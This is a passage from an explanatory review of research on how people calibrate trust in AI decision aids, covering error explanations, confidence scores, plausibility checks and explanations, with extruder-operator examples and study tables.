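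An update that makes the software more accurate can therefore make operators' results worse. Say a plant runs 100 jobs, 80 with standard material and 20 with the new one. The old software is right on all the standard jobs and wrong on all the others. Operators know this, so they set the new material by hand and get 15 of those 20 jobs right, for a total of 95. An update then makes the software right on all 20 jobs with the new material but wrong on ten of the standard ones. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but operators who keep their old habits now get 70 standard jobs and 15 others right, a total of 85. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* therefore recommends that developers keep updates compatible with what users have come to expect.

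### Explaining errors and practising with them

Operators can learn an error boundary by seeing errors, by hearing about them, or both. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) studied the combination in three experiments, in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, including when they were unwarranted.

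This explanation was true of the AI, and it helped people who would otherwise have abandoned a good aid. But people cannot tell from a general reason for errors how often they occur or which answers are wrong. They may simply find a mistake more excusable once they know its cause. To calibrate trust, an operator would have to hear that the software is often wrong with the new supplier's material, not merely that unfamiliar materials can lead to errors.

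*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training leads people to check its advice more. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies, and some of them encountered failures of the aid during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the necessary information participants looked at to verify each diagnosis. Those who had encountered failures checked significantly more, though some still checked too little. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked too little.

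The two experiments suggest that what people do with their knowledge of errors matters. In the plant simulation, participants could look up the facts behind a diagnosis, so greater caution led to useful checks. The students had only the picture to judge by. However, the plant experiment was small, and it is uncertain how long such caution lasts once an aid has worked well for months.

Narayanan and Feigh's more recent experiment shows that good information about an AI can reduce checking. Eighty people chose where to put food and a generator in a storm-hit city. One AI assistant recommended a site for the food and another recommended a site for the generator. Each assistant was right half the time. Some participants received instructions explaining why the assistants made mistakes. They decided faster, opened fewer sources of information and agreed with the assistants more often than participants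 without the instructions. But they were no better at accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

In the version of the task where the assistants worked from conflicting maps, participants without the instructions made better decisions on average. Narayanan and Feigh think the visible conflict made these participants more vigilant, while those with the instructions initially had an illusion of understanding. The group with the instructions improved significantly over the 12 rounds, so it might have caught up in a longer experiment.

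### Disclosing limitations

Developers can also list a system's weak points in advance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, including common failures. Three experiments showed that these descriptions can improve the joint performance of people and AI, but they had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct an answer once they knew it was wrong, which a new extruder operator often can't do.

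The largest of these experiments gives less reason for optimism. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI that classified skin lesions. Each person judged 15 cases. For each case, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how well represented that kind of image was in the training data, and a heatmap, then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

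Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, and three had two examples each (both confident, both unconfident, or one of each). The fifth added a demonstration of a limitation, showing that slightly rotating or blurring an image of the same lesion, or changing its brightness, could greatly alter the AI's output. The researchers also divided participants among five sets of cases, so some people saw better predictions than others.

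Only the demonstration of the limitation detectably affected calibration, and only compared with the introduction without examples. It affected ratings of individual cases but not answers to a general trust questionnaire. The effect on case ratings was inconsistent. It appeared for trust with three of the six performance measures that the researchers used as benchmarks, and for estimated accuracy with four. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

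On average, the set of cases accounted for 31% of the variation in the distance between people's trust and the benchmarks, while the introduction added only 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. A simpler possibility is that people gave similar ratings whatever they saw, since the set accounted for only 6% of the variation in trust itself. In that case, the distance would still differ between sets because the AI's performance differed between them.

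The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is a weak test of whether experience helps, because participants never learned which predictions were correct and the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case did not produce reliable results. An extruder operator who sees the pressure after each adjustment gets far better feedback. When a fault shows up only in the laboratory, days later or on someone else's shift, the operator is closer to the situation of the people judging skin lesions.

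### Confidence scores

Operators who are given a list of the AI's limitations have to recognise when a case falls under one of them. They don't need to do this with a confidence score, which estimates how likely each recommendation is to be right.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such scores with 72 online workers. The workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more. They first made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw a message stating how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the AI's real accuracy.

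Participants relied on the AI about equally at all levels of confidence unless they were shown its confidence scores, in which case they chose its prediction much more often when the score was above 80%. Showing the scores therefore improved calibration, even among participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the AI's answer.

But their final decisions were no more accurate. On their own, participants were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%. When the AI was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too, so their own judgement was no better. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the error boundaries of person and AI largely coincided. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that they had a fact the AI lacked, the marital status of the person in the case, but this made no significant difference. Confidence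 scores should be more useful to an extruder operator who has run the new supplier's material for years than to one who is as likely as the software to misjudge it.

The same paper compared scores with explanations. Nine further participants saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that people would notice when no fact stood out and trust the prediction less, but participants relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence, as they did without any additional information. People often cite this result as evidence that explanations fail to calibrate trust, but each of the groups compared had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed all but a large effect. It also tested only one type of chart.

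Later work on language models shows that the form of the score matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

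| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 73% | 65% |

Shading on words significantly raised agreement, with no sign that the increase was limited to right answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Scores for each step reduced checking. People followed links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants felt able to assess reliability from the display itself.

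These scores were probably worse than those in the income experiment. The researchers did not select them for quality, and they note that language models often remain overconfident when wrong. An operator who replaces their own checks with a confidence score needs the score to be accurate, including for materials missing from the training data.

### Finding out what operators understand

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not mental models. A participant could follow every confidence score correctly without knowing what kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. If the scores were removed, that participant would not know when to trust the AI.

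Rouse and Morris review several ways to study people's mental models. Researchers can train two groups differently and infer from later performance that the groups learned different things. They can fit an equation that links what people see to what they do. They can also assume a particular model, calculate how someone who held it would perform, and compare the result with real performance. A good match does not prove that people hold the assumed model, because many different imperfect models could lead to the same performance.

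Poor performance is ambiguous too. An operator who predicts the pressure badly may misunderstand the extruder, or may understand it but have misread the display. Rouse and Morris think researchers pay too little attention to the second possibility.

The more direct method is to ask people to think aloud while they work, answer questions afterwards or draw a diagram. But much skilled knowledge is hard to put into words. Air traffic controllers, for instance, had trouble describing their mental picture of the traffic. In one study of process control, people's accounts of what they would do differed from what they did. Some people may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

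A fairly simple way to test an operator's model of the AI is to show them past jobs and ask in which ones the software's recommendation was wrong. The researcher can then compare the answers with the records, much as the function *m* above implies. To test the operator's model of the process, the researcher can ask how the pressure will respond to a certain change. Both tests work best with cases that are new to the operator, who may remember old ones.

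Asking people how well they understand a system is much easier than testing their understanding, but much less informative. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their understanding of the AI at 5.65 out of 7 after the introduction and 5.62 after 15 cases. Yet there was no evidence that their trust had become better calibrated, and their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were so similar that participants may not have distinguished between the three.

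A clear explanation can make people feel they understand something because they rarely have to use the explanation right away. Kieras and Bovair made their participants pass a quiz on the *Star Trek* device before going on. Many who had just read the description had trouble with what the selector switch did and what two of the indicator lights meant, and had to go back. Without the quiz, both they and the researchers might have missed these gaps. Gaps in knowledge about an AI are even harder to notice, because an operator who has never seen the software fail with a certain material has no reason to think their model of it is incomplete.

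## Checking advice for plausibility

Operators can notice that a recommendation makes no sense even when they only partly understand the machine. Heider and colleagues' first claim, that explanations let operators check advice, depends on this ability.

### Plausible, true and faithful

People judge plausibility as part of sensemaking, the effort to work out what is going on in a complex situation. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023), Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues describe this judgement as gauging whether it makes sense that something could have happened as it did. They analysed 23 cases of sensemaking and concluded that people build a story as a chain of states, judging at each link whether one state could plausibly lead to the next.

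Suppose an extruder's software recommends more heat in zone three because that zone has cooled, which has made the plastic stiffer and is raising the pressure. An operator can check whether the zone has cooled, whether that would stiffen the plastic enough to matter, and whether more heat would bring the pressure back down. An operator who has just seen the heater working normally may doubt that the zone has cooled. If the screen showed only "pressure too high, raise temperature", the operator would have much less to object to.

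A plausible explanation can still be false. For example, a clogged filter may have caused a rise in pressure that the explanation attributes to something else, or a faulty thermometer may have made a warm zone look cold. Good advice can also seem implausible, for instance if the software has found a combination of settings that works but that nobody at the plant has tried. Plausibility depends on what the operator already believes, so two operators may disagree about the same recommendation.

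An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the software based its advice on. The software might have reacted to the batch number, because earlier batches from that supplier ran at high pressure, while a separate program wrote the text about zone three. That explanation would be unfaithful even if it sounded sensible, though the advice might still work. A faithful explanation can still show that the advice rests on a bad reason.

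### Five premises

The argument that operators can check advice by its plausibility has five premises:

1. The explanation reports the real basis of the recommendation.
2. The operator has relevant knowledge of their own.
3. The operator compares the explanation with that knowledge.
4. Wrong recommendations look implausible more often than right ones.
5. The operator acts on the result.

The need for a faithful explanation is disputed. If the text about zone three omits the role of the batch number, the operator cannot object that the batch number is irrelevant. But Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, as long as the explanation helps the person check the answer. If zone three is cold and more heat will lower the pressure, the operator can safely follow the advice without knowing how the software arrived at it.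 Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better model of the AI over time. Operators therefore need a faithful explanation when they judge the software's reasoning, but not when they can check the conclusion directly.

Checking a solution takes less knowledge than finding one. Fok and Weld cite research on groups in which members who could not solve a problem could still accept a correct solution if they knew enough to recognise it. An extruder operator might never have thought of zone three but can still confirm that it is cold. But the operator's knowledge must come from outside the software. Someone who learned everything they know about the extruder from the software's earlier explanations will find its next one plausible whether or not it is right.

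Operators may also skip the comparison because they are busy, or make it but still confirm advice they doubt because rejecting it requires filling in a form. The comparison does not help even a diligent operator if right and wrong advice seem equally plausible.

### How much a plausible explanation should change

The fourth premise can be expressed as a formula. Odds are the chance that a recommendation is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a system that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If an explanation looks plausible, Bayes' rule gives:

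*odds after the check = odds before × P(looks plausible if right) / P(looks plausible if wrong)*

If the explanation looks implausible, the same formula applies with "implausible" in place of "plausible".

Suppose the odds that a recommendation is right are 4 to 1, and an operator finds the explanation plausible for 90% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones. A plausible explanation then triples the odds to 12 to 1, which is a 92% chance of being right. An implausible one multiplies the original odds by 10/70, which leaves a 36% chance. If the operator also finds the explanation plausible for 90% of wrong recommendations, the odds stay at 4 to 1 whether or not the explanation seems plausible. The table shows both cases for 100 recommendations.

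| Share of wrong advice that looks plausible | Operator's impression | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Plausible | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| 30% | Implausible | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| 90% | Plausible | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| 90% | Implausible | 8 | 2 | 80% |

An operator who reads a convincing explanation 90 times out of 100 may well trust the system more as a result, although they have learned nothing about which recommendations are right.

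Whether an operator should reject implausible recommendations depends on how often wrong ones seem plausible. Suppose an operator makes 100 choices between two options, and the system gives 80 correct recommendations, 72 of which seem plausible. Accepting every recommendation gives 80 correct decisions. If 30% of the wrong recommendations also seem plausible, following plausible advice and rejecting the rest gives 86 correct decisions. If 90% do, the same policy gives only 74.

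If the system were right 95% of the time and the operator's judgement were as good as in the better case above, even the recommendations the operator found implausible would be right 73% of the time. For a system that accurate, an implausible explanation is a reason to look more closely rather than to overrule the advice.

Fok and Weld define strategy-graded reliance as accepting advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. They prefer this standard to grading each decision by its outcome, since a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance. Under this standard, even advice with a 36% chance of being right is worth following if the operator would do worse alone.

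### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The 90% and 30% in this example are invented. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) measured how often two groups of professionals accepted right and wrong advice, with and without explanations.

The first experiment took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers looked at 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards, and approved or rejected each board. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. About half the workers also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

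In the second experiment, in 2024, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They had a similar score, again with or without a heatmap.

Senoner and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of sound boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would judge 86% of the boards correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

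| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

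Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3), without slowing either group down. Of the factory workers with heatmaps, 73% did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This is among the best evidence that explanations can help people at work, because the participants were professionals and the comparison group had the same AI without the explanation.

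Most of the factory workers' improvement, however, came from overruling the AI less often when it was right, which it was on 195 of the 200 boards. The percentages in the table imply that workers without heatmaps wrongly overruled an average of about 13 of those 195 predictions, and workers with heatmaps about three. Of the AI's five errors, workers accepted an average of 0.7 without heatmaps and 0.2 with them. The heatmaps thus prevented about ten mistakes of under-reliance per worker and half a mistake of over-reliance.

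The radiologists' results look less like successful checking. With heatmaps, they accepted both right and wrong predictions more often (up 9.7 and 6.9 points, respectively). If we treat accepting a prediction as finding it plausible, the ratio in the odds formula was about 1.7 both with and without heatmaps, whereas in the factory it rose from about 7 to about 32. Radiologists seem to have become more willing to agree with the AI in general, which improved their results because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

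These ratios are rough because the AI made only five errors in each experiment. Everyone in an experiment saw the same five, so a single unusual image could shift the results considerably. Radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, but Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this fall, so it may be due to chance. Either way, the data show no improvement in the radiologists' ability to catch the AI's mistakes.

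### Why the heatmaps worked better in the factory

The two kinds of heatmap came from different methods. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Senoner and colleagues explain that they trained the factory AI only on images of faultless boards, 50 of each type. It scored a new board by its similarity to these images, and the heatmap coloured the places where the board differed. All workers also had a reference image of a faultless board on the screen. To check a bright spot, they could compare it with the same area of the reference image and see whether, say, a component was missing.

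For the X-rays, a neural network trained on 224,316 images produced the score. A second method, GradCAM, then estimated which regions had influenced the score most and marked them with bright patches. The radiologists still had to decide whether the shadow under a patch was a lesion, and they had no image of the same chest without a lesion for comparison.

The reconstruction is also less certain. Senoner and colleagues produced heatmaps for the X-rays with two other methods, and these correlated with GradCAM's at 0.92 and 0.63 on average. The methods broadly agreed, but even perfect agreement would not prove any of them faithful.

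Radiologists also had good reason to be cautious. Missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, and even without heatmaps they found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%. The heatmaps mainly helped them avoid false alarms. Of the 43 X-rays without lesions, the average radiologist flagged about 14 without heatmaps and about 10 with them.

The factory task, by contrast, required little specialist knowledge. Heatmaps raised online workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as they raised that of experienced factory workers. The reference image probably gave the online workers most of what they needed to know.

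The heatmaps may have let workers judge the AI's reasons, or they may only have directed their eyes to the right spot, in which case a plain circle around the suspicious area might have worked as well. The experiments do not show which is true, because no group received a pointer without an explanation. The difference may not matter to a plant manager, but it matters for predicting whether a similar display would help someone choose extruder settings, where there is no spot to look at and no picture of the correct answer.

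### What a check costs

Comparing a bright spot with a reference image takes a second or two, but other checks take much longer, and people may decide they are not worth the trouble. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the time and effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of a correct answer, often without being aware of it. On this view, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

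Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

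The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced this over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns. People could solve a small maze almost as easily as they could trace the path, but a large maze was hard to solve.

The form of the explanation also mattered. In another experiment, participants received the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"). The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but was tedious to follow, and over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation. The 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This result has limited practical use because the researchers knew where the AI had gone wrong, and a real system that could detect its errors so reliably could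 correct them before giving advice.

People also checked more when they had more to gain. Over-reliance fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the final experiment, participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to follow and when the mazes were difficult.

As a rough example, suppose bad extruder settings produce €200 of scrap, and a full check costs €20 in working time and always reveals an error in time to correct it. If the system is right 80% of the time and gives no explanation, a full check saves an average of €40 in scrap (20% of €200). That is more than the check costs, so it is worth doing every time.

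With explanations, 90% of good recommendations and 30% of bad ones look plausible, as before. If a recommendation looks plausible, the chance that it is wrong falls to 8%, and the expected saving from a full check falls to about €15, which is less than the check costs. If it looks implausible, the expected saving is about €127. The operator should therefore judge plausibility first and fully check only the 22 recommendations in 100 that look implausible. Six bad recommendations in 100 will get through, but checking all the plausible ones would cost more than the scrap it prevented.

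If the explanation also cuts the cost of a full check from €20 to €10, perhaps by naming the one sensor that matters, checking everything becomes worthwhile again. An explanation can help by making errors look suspicious or by making them cheaper to find. The plant usually pays for the scrap while the operator does the checking, so operators may check less than this calculation suggests unless the plant gives them the time.

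### Advice that is easier to check than to work out

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make it easier to check whether the AI's answer is correct. In their view, most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but don't help people judge it.

Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, most of which used feature-importance explanations. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those three it also occurred when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence score.

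The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, in studies whose results were already public. In a fairer test, researchers would classify the explanations before anyone knew the results. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. Radiologists with heatmaps did better than radiologists without them, and that improvement is useful even if another way of combining person and machine might do better still.

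The theory explains why the same type of explanation can succeed in one task and fail in another. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that highlights text to support its answers. If it answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader cannot tell whether the reviewer goes on to condemn the film. Senoner and colleagues' later experiments fit this pattern. Workers could work out what a bright spot on a circuit board meant, but radiologists often could not do so for an X-ray.

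Mazes are an extreme case because finding the way out is slow but tracing a given path is quick. Fok and Weld compare them to NP-complete problems in computer science. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of these problems quickly, but every known method of finding a solution may take impractically long. Even when checking is quick, it may confirm an answer but not rule one out. If a suggested path goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but another path may lead to the same exit.

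Small changes to the question can also make an explanation useless. If the task is to find the exit with the shortest route, seeing the AI's route to one exit does not help much, because the route to another exit might be shorter. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all the exits. On the extruder, five past runs at nearly the same settings are good evidence that the recommended settings will give an acceptable pressure. They do not show that these settings are the best, so an operator who wants to reduce energy use or scrap would also need to see the alternatives.

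Some advice cannot be verified. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which depends on events that neither a human nor the AI can know about. A recommendation for the extruder is also partly a prediction, because the next bag of granulate may behave differently from the last. But the operator will soon see whether the recommendation was right, and can often check something relevant beforehand.

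### Evidence and explanations

Unlike an explanation, evidence lets people reach their own conclusions. Two studies from 2026 examined what happens when people have both.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online participants judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents the AI had used, and then either accept the verdict or ask for more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict with a certainty score.

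| | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts, but they led people to open fewer documents. Some participants apparently relied on the explanations instead of the evidence. People named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, which makes sense if people check the evidence when they have doubts.

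Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that an explanation has little effect on whether people accept an AI's output when the evidence is one click away. Convenience probably mattered, because in earlier studies they cite, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people followed the links only 10 to 28% of the time. They also conclude that access to evidence helps people evaluate the output, but their experiment cannot establish this because every group had access to the evidence documents.

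An explanation can point to the evidence, so the two need not compete. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% at the end. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59% of the time.

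Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, and another disagreed with 80% confidence. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation referred to the wording of the question.

Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers with the features of explanations that people chose to follow. The two lists mostly differed. For example, coherent reasoning was a good sign that an answer was correct, but people tended to choose explanations that contained quotations. Reliance on specific evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists.

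This study was observational, however. The AI systems wrote their own explanations, and those that cited clues may also have been better at answering questions, or the questions may have been easier. When teams revised an answer, the researchers attributed 55% of the decisions to agreement between AI systems, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 4% to an explanation. Quiz players are also well placed to use a citation, because they have the question in front of them and can compare it with the explanation in seconds.

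On the extruder, the closest equivalent would be an explanation that names something the operator can observe. The operator can easily test "Zone three has cooled to 184 degrees" with a second thermometer, if there is one, and can check in the records of similar past runs how more heat affected the pressure. "Temperature contributed 60% to this recommendation" gives the operator nothing to test. Where the process allows it, the operator can also make half of the recommended change and watch the pressure before making the rest. However, the extruder's response is so non-linear that half the change may have almost no effect even if the full change is correct.

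## When plausibility misleads: convincing errors and correct advice that looks wrong

A plausibility check can fail in two ways. The operator may confirm a bad recommendation from the extruder's software because the reasons sound sensible, or reject a good one because it contradicts what they believe about the machine. More convincing explanations could reduce mistaken rejections, but they may well increase mistaken confirmations.

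### Wrong scores for job applicants

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the explanations gave people a good chance of catching errors. The 218 participants, tested in 2022, rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, on a scale from 0 to 100%. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. For three applicants, the score matched the judgement of six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40 points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% got 20%.

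Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars downwards as well. In one case, the chart showed the applicant's grade as a serious disadvantage and their English as a smaller one, but the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that the algorithm had misjudged the applicant.

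Participants noticed that something was wrong, as their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by an average of 27 points, compared with 15 for the right ones. But participants given explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those given none. Explanations made no significant difference for right scores.

The effect was small, with explanations accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the wrong scores. The analysis was also exploratory, although Hunsicker and colleagues had written in their advance plan that explanations might convince people rather than help them understand. Even so, the result is discouraging for plausibility checks, because the evidence against the explanation was on the same page. People with explanations also felt they understood the algorithm better, rating their understanding at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for those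 without.

Hunsicker and colleagues think that people detect errors through violated expectations. Someone reads a CV, forms a rough idea of the applicant and is surprised when the score is much lower. After each applicant, participants rated how far the score was from what they had expected, and wrong scores surprised them more (3.36 out of 5, compared with 2.74). The researchers then used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Surprise statistically accounted for the whole difference in trust between right and wrong scores. It accounted for less than half of the difference in behaviour:

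*12.3 points further from wrong scores = 5.3 through surprise + 7.0 by other routes*

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number one sees, may partly explain why behaviour did not follow surprise more closely. Participants reported their surprise only after rating the applicant, so the analysis cannot prove that the surprise came before the rating.

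The explanations did not make the wrong scores more surprising. A chart can only contradict expectations that the reader already has. Someone who has skimmed the CV sees a low score and five low bars that agree with it, and may take that agreement as confirmation. On the extruder, a faulty temperature reading could similarly produce both a bad recommendation and an explanation consistent with it.

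### More agreement, right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that explanations can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases in which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. All the groups with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's recommendation.

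For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with an explanation of the AI's recommended answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. With beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants had learned to rely on the AI less because most could easily spot its mistakes on this task. This fits the idea that people need some independent knowledge to resist a convincing explanation.

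The researchers also tried showing people arguments for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Explanations may also fail because they tell people nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and found that the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people lacked. In a second experiment, where people tried to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions. Readers can see that "delicious" is praise, but may not know which words are typical of fake reviews.

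Clinicians have more knowledge to draw on than online workers, but they too can follow advice that comes with a visibly bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and an AI estimated the likelihood of each of three diagnoses. For some patients, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

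Clinicians were right in 73% of diagnoses without AI. The table shows how this changed with it.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians who saw them did slightly better than those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have helped by several points, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the harm. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians must understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it. A doctor cannot tell from a bright patch on a bone that the model is in effect estimating the patient's age.

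### Drone alerts on a dashboard and in a chat

Operators can now question some systems in ordinary language. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, compared this with a conventional dashboard. Their 57 participants reviewed 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another could open a dashboard with feature importance, counterfactuals and a tool for testing what would happen if a reading changed. A third could get the same information by chatting with a language model. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system was right about 14 and wrong about six, and made sure its confidence scores did not reveal the errors.

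| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants made a first decision before using the interface and a final one afterwards. Both kinds of explanation helped them correct their own mistakes when the system was right. When the system was wrong, participants with explanations were much more likely to give up a correct first decision. The chat group kept only 11% of their correct first decisions in these cases.

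People who used explanations still made more correct decisions overall, because the system was right more often than not. But anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, almost as often as the chat group. If the system's accuracy fell, perhaps because attackers changed their methods, this habit of agreeing would lead to more wrong decisions.

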